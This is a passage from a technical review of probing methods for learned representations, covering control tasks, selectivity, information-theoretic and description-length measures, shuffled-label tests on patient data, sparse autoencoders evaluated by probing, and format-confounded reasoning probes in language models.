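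For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary one tag, in about the same proportions as the real tags, and used it for every occurrence of the word. "Love" might be tagged as a numeral everywhere, whether it was a noun or a verb in the sentence. Because these tags don't depend on grammar, the probe can predict them only by identifying the word from its vector and applying the tag it learned in training. It can therefore do no better than chance on words that aren't in the training sentences.

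Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

These are the results for layer 1, in percent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
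| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with a large neural network added 0.1 points on the real task, tagging parts of speech, and more than 20 on the random one. The real task needed little of the extra capacity, since a hidden layer of 10 units did almost as well as one of 1,000. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting by switching off random units during training, did not make these probes more selective. Even the linear probe memorised 71% of the random tags.

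A less selective probe may still be the better choice. Hewitt and Liang also used probes to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. A neural network reached 92.3% accuracy, and a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0%. Although the network's selectivity was −0.7, Hewitt and Liang concluded that the bilinear probe probably could not extract some of the information about sentence structure.

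Selectivity reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The untrained network in this table applies random weights to the layer 0 vectors.

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Neural network: accuracy | Neural network: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

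With both probes, accuracy is higher on layer 1 but selectivity is higher on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 do slightly better because the word is easier to identify from that layer, and most words have a usual part of speech. The linear probe's accuracy on random tags fits this explanation, falling from 71.2% on layer 1 to 65.2% on layer 2. Probes on layer 2 are hardly more accurate than probes on an untrained network, but they seem to rely less on identifying words.

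### What a perfect probe would measure

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between finding information in a representation and learning the task. Their argument starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a representation $Z$ and a covariate $Y$,

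$$I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)$$

where the entropy $H(Y)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify $Y$, and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the number still needed by someone who knows $Z$. The encoder computes $Z$ from the input $X$ alone, and processing never adds information. The formal version of this rule is the data-processing inequality:

$$I(Z;Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

The two sides are equal if the encoder gives every input a different vector, because the vector then identifies the input. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this holds for BERT, another language model, if we ignore numerical rounding. By the same argument, if a brain-scan encoder never gave two scans the same vector, each vector would hold all of its scan's information about age, even if the encoder's weights were random.

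A probe can only give a lower bound on this information. If its average loss on new data is $L$ bits per label, then

$$I(Z;Y)\ge H(Y)-L$$

A more accurate probe lowers $L$ and tightens the bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. But a perfect probe would give the same result for every encoder that keeps its inputs distinct. It would measure how much information the input contains about the covariate and could not rank the encoders.

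They also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves remembering many words. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table of the tags seen in training, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising.

They compared BERT with fastText, whose vectors depend only on the word, instead of using random labels. The parts of speech in their English data had an entropy of 3.61 bits. After training, probes on fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and probes on BERT left 0.23, so context supplied only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in five of the eleven languages tested. When the task was to label the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in all eleven, by up to 12%.

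For part-of-speech tagging in Finnish, the estimated gain from BERT was −0.06 bits. The true gain can't be negative if BERT's vectors identify the word, as the theory assumes. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to how hard it is to learn from limited data, although they had trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best. Even their strongest probes therefore partly measured how hard the information was to extract. The inequality undermines claims about how much a representation contains, but encoders can still differ in how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

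### Counting the labels a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from a representation by how much it helps compress them. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. If a probe they share gives the correct label a probability $p$, the sender can transmit that label in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits for 0.9 and 3.3 bits for 0.1.

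At first the two have no trained probe. In online coding, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all $n$ labels have been sent. The description length is

$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_i(y_j\mid z_j)$$

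where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels and $t_S=n$. A probe that learns quickly makes the later blocks cheap, while one that needs many examples pays for its early mistakes.

Suppose half of 1,600 people have a diagnosis, and probes on representations A and B both end up predicting it with 90% accuracy. A's probe reaches 90% after 100 labels, but B's needs 800. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each probe gives every answer a probability equal to its current accuracy.

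| Labels transmitted | A: accuracy | A: bits | B: accuracy | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe yet | 100 | no probe yet | 100 |
| 101–200 | 90% | 47 | 50% | 100 |
| 201–400 | 90% | 94 | 60% | 194 |
| 401–800 | 90% | 188 | 75% | 325 |
| 801–1,600 | 90% | 375 | 90% | 375 |
| Total | | 803 | | 1,094 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits. A saves about half of that and B less than a third. The final accuracy doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a clinic with only 200 diagnosed patients. If people contribute several recordings each, all of a person's recordings should go in the same block, as they should go in the same cross-validation fold.

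Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. The lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Length: real tags | Length: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the random tags were easier to predict than the real ones but took far more bits to transmit. Voita and Titov call the description length correct here and the accuracy wrong. But the accuracies are reasonable measures of what the probe can predict, because a word's random tag never changes, while its real tag can depend on context that layer 0 lacks. The description length also reflects how hard the tags are to learn, and the random tags are harder because the probe must memorise them word by word.

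Description length was also more stable than accuracy. In 8 of 10 probe settings, accuracy on layer 0 was higher for the random tags, but description length was always shorter for the real tags. Across five random seeds, accuracy sometimes ranked layer 1 first and sometimes layer 2, whereas description length clearly separated the two layers.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits than they save. On layer 1 of the model, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random tags. The variational code ranked the model's layers in the same order as their other code.

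Selectivity and description length rank the layers differently. Layer 1 gives the shorter code for parts of speech, 96,000 bits against 115,000 for layer 2, but layer 2 is more selective. Layer 1 is the better choice for tagging words with few labelled examples. Selectivity is relevant to a different question, whether the probe depends on recognising individual words.

Description length has its own drawback: it grows with the dataset if the representation doesn't determine the labels completely, because every new label adds bits. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) proposes surplus description length, which subtracts the description length under the best possible predictions. If 90% accuracy is the best anyone could do in the example above, each label takes at least 0.469 bits, or 750 bits for all 1,600. The surplus is then 53 bits for A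 and 344 for B. Neither would grow if more people joined the study and both probes stayed at 90%.

### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information instead. They begin by fixing a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

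$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[Z](Y)\big]$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest loss without seeing $Z$. Usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information.

With a restricted family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, because unlimited computation could break the code. A reader who can't break it learns almost nothing until someone decrypts the message, so decryption increases the usable information. An encoder can likewise increase the information a probe can use, which is why Alain and Bengio's probes improved with depth.

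In the earlier example where the attribute was the sign of $z_1z_2$, the usable information is zero for a logistic probe and one bit for a predictor that can multiply. For linear regression with normally distributed errors of fixed size, Xu and colleagues show that usable information equals $R^2$ times the variance of the target. A well-estimated $R^2$ for age therefore measures the information that a linear probe can use. Comparing it with the same probe's $R^2$ on the raw input shows how much of that information the encoder has made usable.

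Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the family, so it doesn't account for how many labels are needed to find that predictor. If the probe's best result is 90% on both A and B, they have the same usable information even though their description lengths differ. Usable information also depends on which probes $\mathcal V$ includes, so researchers still have to decide what kind of predictor matters for their purpose.

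### Random labels for people

In data about people, each person can be treated as a word, and each of their recordings as an occurrence of that word. Two kinds of random label are useful, for different purposes.

Shuffled labels test whether a score could be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the diagnoses or ages among people, repeats the whole analysis, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. If $s$ is the real score and $s_b$ the score after shuffle $b$ of $B$, the p-value is

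$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: s_b\ge s\}}{B+1}$$

With 1,000 shuffles of the labels, the p-value can't be lower than about 0.001. Each repetition should include every step that used the labels, because choosing features or settings can raise the scores on shuffled data too. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia* repeated the full nested cross-validation, including feature selection and tuning, for all 1,000 shuffles.

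This test is easy to pass. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used probes on 13 language models to sort the evidence supplied with a question into three classes. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.33 with shuffled ones. The probes had clearly found something related to the real classes, but it could have been a superficial difference, such as the length of the text.

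Giving each person one random label for all their recordings tests whether the probe can succeed by recognising individuals. The probe trains on some of each person's recordings and is tested on others. The label is unrelated to health, so a score above chance must come from recognising people. In Saeb and colleagues' imaginary study of four walkers, a classifier would predict any such labels perfectly, because each person always walks at a distinctive speed.

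Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) turned this into a formal test in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*. They shuffled the diagnoses between people while keeping each person's recordings together. In one simulation, 20 people had 10 to 20 recordings each, and the disease had no effect on the recordings. When a person's recordings could fall in both the training and test data, the classifier had an AUC of 0.80. Over 10,000 shuffles, the median AUC was 0.77, and about 30% of shuffles did at least as well as the real diagnoses, so the high score came from recognising people. When all of a person's recordings were in the same set, the AUC was 0.57, which was also consistent with chance.

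Shuffling the labels recording by recording would have hidden the problem. It breaks the link between the recordings and disease, and also means a person's recordings no longer all share a label, so the shuffled scores centre on 0.5. Compared with those scores, even an AUC of 0.77 would have had a p-value of about 0.00000006, and the classifier would have seemed to detect a disease that had no effect.

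In another simulation with a real disease effect, the AUC was 0.97 when the same people appeared in both the training and test sets and 0.95 when each person appeared in only one. No shuffle of the labels scored as high. The test can therefore detect a real effect even when the classifier also recognises people. But a score slightly above chance on random labels doesn't always indicate a problem. When people differed only in disease, the median AUC over shuffles was still 0.55.

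*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applied the same check to movement recordings. When each child's recordings appeared in both the training and test sets, a classifier identified individual children with 100% accuracy, and shuffling diagnoses child by child confirmed that this overlap had inflated the diagnostic score. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* notes that the method needs one label per person. The method therefore doesn't directly apply to a symptom that comes and goes.

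If the people in the test set are all new to the probe, their random labels are unpredictable and the control score is always close to chance. A score near chance therefore doesn't rule out the confounding between identity and diagnosis that Little described. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) examined this problem with three EEG encoders and four datasets, and found that differences between people accounted for 13 to 89 times as much of the variation in the frozen representations as they would in random noise.

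Restricted shuffling can test for a confounder that the researchers have recorded. If some hospitals contributed a larger share of patients than others, they can shuffle diagnoses only among people from the same hospital. Each hospital keeps its share of patients, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still score above chance by detecting the hospital. A probe trained on the real diagnoses has to score higher than that. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* used this approach on recordings of neurons, for example by shuffling labels separately within correct and incorrect trials.

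### The choice of control

The same idea has spread to other kinds of data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting an internal state from a language model's written reasoning would let the model recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control assigned each position its own random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes on the main layers beat the second control, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had found more than position.

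*Refit the Probe* (2026) studied models that track a changing quantity through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control swapped whole runs of labels between sequences, much as Chaibub Neto and colleagues kept each person's recordings together. On the odd-or-even task, control accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

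These controls differ because each tests one shortcut, and selectivity depends on which shortcut the researcher has in mind. Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build one for properties of whole sentences. Barez and colleagues describe a control task simply as one that assigns random labels to inputs. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) presents Probe-Ably, software that by default gives each example its own random label. If no example recurs in the test data, even a probe with unlimited memory can't predict such labels. Selectivity is then accuracy minus chance and no longer measures the ability to memorise.

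Selectivity can be hard to interpret even when the control task gives each word one random label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used selectivity to follow what language models learn during training. For two measures of sentence structure, selectivity rose steadily but stayed negative, because the probes could recognise words more easily than they could work out the structure. For tasks about short word sequences, the control score was below zero, so selectivity was higher than the score on the real task. In such cases, changes in selectivity during training may be informative, but its sign and size depend heavily on the control.

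Control tasks also rest on the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this. Its method uses a trained prompt to get answers from the language model itself, without a separate classifier, yet it scored 74% on random tags. It was the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. Hewitt and Liang's own results show that the representation matters, since the same linear probe's accuracy on random tags ranged from 65% on ELMo's layer 2 to 76% on the untrained network. Low selectivity can mean that the probe has too much capacity or that the representation makes words easy to recognise.

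The choice between accuracy and loss can matter as much as the choice of control. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' comparison with word vectors have very similar errors if both use the probe's loss. In its English experiments, selectivity measured by accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the word-vector comparison measured by loss, and only 0.13 with selectivity itself measured by loss.

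Subtracting a control also adds uncertainty, because the control score is itself an estimate. Zhu and colleagues show that the theoretical limit on the error is twice as large for a difference between two probes as for one probe. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tested whether language models had seen benchmark questions during training. Braun used probes to compare questions the models might have seen with questions believed to be new, then subtracted an estimate of how well a probe could separate the two sets by surface differences in the text. In four tests, that estimate varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the scores from shuffled labels did. One result had a p-value of 0.0075 when Braun treated the correction as exact, and 0.0745 after allowing for its uncertainty.

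## Sparse autoencoders in language models scored by probing

A probe that receives only one number can learn very little by itself, so its success is better evidence about the representation than the success of a large network used as a probe. Researchers use such one-number probes to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which convert a language model's internal activations into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. They hope that each number stands for one concept. The probes predict labels of texts, such as whether a review is positive or which language a document is in.

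### From activations to latents

At each layer, a language model computes a vector of activations for every token (a word or part of a word). In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this vector has 768 numbers. A single number often seems to respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than the vector has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap, but the overlap causes little interference because few concepts are present at once.

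A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Unlike the autoencoders in earlier sections, it usually outputs more numbers than it receives. These numbers are called latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, computed the latents $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat x$ of an activation vector $x$ as

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big)\qquad\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

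TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error. Other sparse autoencoders have no fixed $k$ and add a penalty on the sum of the latents to this error. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents and took GPT-4's activations as input.

To find out what a latent stands for, a person or another language model reads the texts on which it is active.

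A sparse autoencoder computes its latents from the language model's activations, so the latents cannot add information (the data-processing inequality). They could make the existing information easier to use if one latent can replace a weighted sum of hundreds of activations.

### One probe per latent

Gao and colleagues collected 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels, covering the sentiment of product reviews, the topics of news articles, people's occupations and so on. For each dataset they trained a separate logistic probe on every latent and recorded the lowest loss:

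$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \mathbb E\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label, $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, and $z_i$ is latent $i$ before the TopK step, when it is still a weighted sum of the activations. Each probe is therefore a linear probe on the activations, but the autoencoder sets its direction and only a scale and an offset are left to fit. An ordinary linear probe could learn the same direction or a better one, so the measure tests whether the autoencoder found a useful direction without labels.

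On GPT-2 small, the scores first improved and then got worse as Gao and colleagues let more latents be active at once. They were worse at $k=512$ active latents, which is close to the model's 768 dimensions. With that many active latents, an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations well by learning something like principal components, and many of its latents are then active on a large share of text. Gao and colleagues do not explain the initial improvement. One plausible reason is that when very few latents can be active, the autoencoder uses them for whatever reduces the reconstruction error most and leaves out concepts that reduce it only a little.

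Autoencoders with more latents generally scored better. The best latent beat the best single activation by a wide margin. For GPT-4, the score improved as the autoencoder trained, although its training didn't use the labels. Gao and colleagues call the measure "quite noisy" and point out that it depends on strong assumptions about which concepts a model should have.

### The best of many latents

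Picking the best latent can produce a good score by luck. Suppose an autoencoder has 131,072 latents, none of them related to the label, and a researcher tests them all on 100 texts, half of them positive. If the latents are independent and roughly normally distributed, the best will have an AUC of about 0.75. With 1,000 texts, it will still be about 0.58. The formula above doesn't separate the texts used to choose the latent from those used to score it, so an autoencoder with more latents is more likely to score well by chance.

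A held-out set removes this inflation. The researcher chooses the latent and fits the probe on the training texts, then scores that one latent on texts not used for either step. In the example, the expected AUC falls to 0.5. The test score can still be too low for the autoencoder as a whole, because a useless latent may score higher than a useful one on a small training set and be chosen instead.

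*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, scored latents on 35 yes-or-no tasks made from five datasets, with 4,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out test texts per task. It averaged each latent over a text's tokens and chose the latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. Every autoencoder clearly beat probes on single activations, which reached an accuracy of 0.65 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

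Among the tens of thousands of directions in a large dictionary of latents, some will point roughly towards a given concept by chance. This gives the dictionary another advantage, which a held-out set doesn't remove because those directions will work on new texts too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured this by training autoencoders with some weights frozen at random values. They used SAEBench's probing tasks and the same layer of Gemma-2-2B.

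At one sparsity setting, the best single latent reached an accuracy of 0.70 in a fully trained autoencoder, 0.70 in one with a frozen random decoder, and 0.65 in one with a frozen random encoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the size of the dictionary can inflate probing scores by itself. Their best evidence is the frozen-encoder result. The frozen-decoder result is weaker evidence because the probe never uses the decoder, and the encoder was trained normally in that case.

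Single activations score 0.65, the same as the frozen encoder. Guessing scores 0.50 and a trained autoencoder scores 0.70, so most of the improvement over guessing requires no learned directions.

### Latents against the original activations

Single activations are a weak baseline, since nobody would use only one to detect a concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on latents with good probes on the whole activation vector. They expected latents to help most when labels were scarce or sometimes wrong. If an autoencoder already has a latent for sentiment, a probe should need few examples to find it, and a few wrong labels shouldn't matter much.

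They assembled 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels and took the activations at each text's last token, mainly from Gemma-2-9B. To build each latent probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the classes in the training data and fitted a penalised logistic regression. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and a small neural network, all trained on the original activations.

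Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who tries several methods, keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data and then uses it on test data. They measured how much the test AUC changed when the researcher could also try latent probes. Choosing the method on validation data avoids picking the best of many test results. This approach doesn't work when the validation data are unlike the test data, so for wrong labels and shifted texts they compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression.

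| Condition | What they varied | Result for latent probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training texts | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Noisy labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Worse than logistic regression on average |
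| Shifted test data | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

They repeated all but the last test on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no advantage. They used the layer of Gemma where the baselines did best, which may have favoured the baselines. But they also used test scores to decide which autoencoders to include and how many latents to give the probe, which slightly favoured the latents.

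A latent can fail on shifted data because it does not respond to the same phrase in another language. In one task, the probe had to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". One latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 after translation into French. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found the latent most active on the English version and inactive on the French. They also removed latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUC by 0.02 and 0.05 in two tasks and did not help in a third, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

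Linear probes on activations also have trouble with shifted data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that when a model has more concepts than dimensions, a linear probe can fail on combinations of concepts that did not occur together in the probe's training data. It proposes keeping sparse latents but computing them separately for each input by optimisation instead of with a trained encoder.

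### Why the early gains shrank

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that probes on latents slightly outperformed a baseline. They used a single dataset and gave the probe each latent's highest value over all the tokens of a text, instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues later tested this method on a random selection of their own datasets.

When both probes used only the last token, the latent probe beat the baseline on 2.2% of the datasets. When the latent probe used each latent's highest value across all tokens and the baseline still used the last token, that share rose to 19.6%. Much of the gain came from using the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the baseline an attentive probe with one query, which learns which tokens to use, and allowed both methods to use either the last token or the whole text. The latent probe's share of wins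 fell to 8.7%. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, but the paper mentions 60 datasets, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Bricken and colleagues had also used the whole text for their baseline, by taking the highest value of each activation over all tokens. That method suits latents better than activations. A latent's highest value shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the text, but the original activations usually represent a concept as a direction across many numbers. Taking the highest value of each number separately mixes values from different tokens and can destroy that direction.

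Gallifant and colleagues also reported a positive result, after reducing each latent to "on" or "off" and comparing the latents only with baselines that read a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on-off step, the latent probes got worse. The apparent value of the new representation depended on how much effort went into the baseline, as it did with correlation tables for brain scans.

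### Comparing one autoencoder with another

Probing scores can be useful even when latents don't beat the original activations, because developers also use them to decide which of two autoencoders is better. But the scores often differ too little to settle this. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and found that their probing scores fell within a narrow range. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types released over about 14 months. Newer types did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

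In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured the noise by scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. With SAEBench's original five datasets, a difference in one-latent accuracy between two single runs had to exceed 3.5 percentage points to be reliable. With a newer version based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, 0.4 points was enough. This version was the most reliable measure Chanin tested. It clearly separated autoencoders of very different designs but barely separated four variants of one design, each trained three times.

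To test whether the measure was correct as well as repeatable, Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained 35 autoencoders on them. Each autoencoder's true quality was the average similarity between its directions and the known ones. The accuracy of one-latent probes had a rank correlation of 0.70 with true quality when the probes detected single concepts that the autoencoders had room to learn. The correlation was 0.01, as it should be, for concepts they had no room to learn.

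With 16 latents per probe, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Autoencoders of very different quality can therefore get similarly good probing scores. The artificial data were also built to follow the superposition hypothesis, so the correlation may be weaker in real language models.

### Are latents meant for prediction at all?

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that prediction is the wrong test, because latents are meant for finding concepts that nobody thought to label and for explaining what a model represents. Someone who has labelled examples of a concept can train an ordinary probe. Karvonen and colleagues accept part of this, calling sparse probing "diagnostic in nature" rather than a practical application. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

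The reply is right that a tool for discovery doesn't have to predict better than a supervised probe. But if a latent stands for living rooms, it should be active when a French text mentions one. Probing can refute claims about what a latent stands for, even if it can't measure how useful latents are for discovery.

Kantamneni and colleagues did make discoveries with latents. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. When the researchers checked the texts, they found that ChatGPT's more often ended with a full stop and the human ones more often with a space. The probes could thus succeed without recognising anything about the writing. However, an ordinary logistic probe, applied to millions of tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation and would have led to the same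 discovery.

They found something similar in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent was active on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its activity did not match the label were mislabelled, such as "He will can go", which CoLA lists as grammatical. The vote of three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences.

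Kantamneni and colleagues call it remarkable that the single latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right. A classifier that fits the labels less closely will tend to show this pattern whether or not it is better at detecting ungrammatical sentences.

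Latents do have practical advantages for probing. Public websites list descriptions for many of them, and a probe on several latents can reveal separate clues that a single linear probe blends. However, the descriptions are not always right. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Researchers can also score the descriptions directly. One language model describes a latent after reading texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Korznikov and colleagues found that these predictions were 90% accurate for a fully trained autoencoder and 88% accurate for one whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points. They argue that understandable latents therefore don't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's real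 concepts.

The directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but this restriction still let them reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept's direction. With a completely random encoder, only about 30% of latents had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate, so training clearly made latents easier to describe.

If latents correspond to concepts that the model really uses, the important ones should reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that most did not in five models. They measured a latent's importance by how much setting it to zero worsened the language model's predictions. On average, between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important latents in each model had no close match in a second autoencoder trained on the same data,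 compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan traced the problem to a few extremely large activations, which put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Each autoencoder rebuilt that direction from a different group of latents. The direction also made reconstruction look far better than it was. One model's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the 50 most important latents had a match in another run. But the share among all latents remained between 44% and 68%, so many of the concepts found with one autoencoder would be missing from another.

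## Reasoning probes that read the question format: confounded labels

Kantamneni and colleagues' probes could separate ChatGPT's writing from people's by checking whether a text ended with a full stop. Held-out texts don't expose a confounder like this, because the final punctuation is correlated with the label in the test data too. In 2026, two studies of language models found that probes that seemed to detect something about the model's thinking may have been detecting the question's format. Studies that combine patients from several hospitals can have the same problem.

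### Three kinds of reasoning from three benchmarks

Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Induction generalises from examples, and abduction picks the explanation that best fits the evidence. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents the three differently. They used 250 logic problems from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, 250 science questions from ARC-Challenge for induction, and 250 questions from αNLI for abduction. In αNLI, the model reads two observations and chooses the hypothesis that best explains them. They labelled each question solely by the benchmark it came from.

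They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt and trained a logistic probe on each layer, with five-fold cross-validation. At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Researchers often take such a score as evidence that a model has a separate representation for each kind.

Sahoo and colleagues then ran four checks. A probe trained to predict the benchmark was also 100% accurate, as it had to be, because the benchmark and the kind of reasoning are the same variable.

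Another classifier received only the number of answer options, which is two in αNLI and four in the other benchmarks. Its reported accuracy is 33.3%, no better than guessing, but this figure is probably a mistake. A working classifier would identify all 250 αNLI questions and get half of the other 500 right by giving them all the same label, for an accuracy of 67%.

The probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly when only questions with four options were kept, so the number of options can't explain the whole result. But logic problems and science questions also differ in topic, vocabulary and possibly the reasoning they require, and this check doesn't show which difference the probe detected.

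For the last check, Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction from the activations. A probe on what remained had an accuracy of about 33.5%, close to chance. They conclude that the format explains all of the original separation.

This conclusion is too strong, because subtracting the effect of the benchmark also subtracts the effect of the label. Let $h_i$ be the activations for question $i$, and $\bar h_{s(i)}$ the average over all questions from the same benchmark. Ignoring the ridge penalty and the other two variables, the subtraction leaves

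$$r_i=h_i-\bar h_{s(i)}$$

All three groups now have an average of zero. When groups of equal size have the same average, the logistic loss is lowest with all weights at zero, so a linear probe can only guess. It would fail even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning separately. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove genuine signal, and leave for later work a version that removes only the number of options and the response length.

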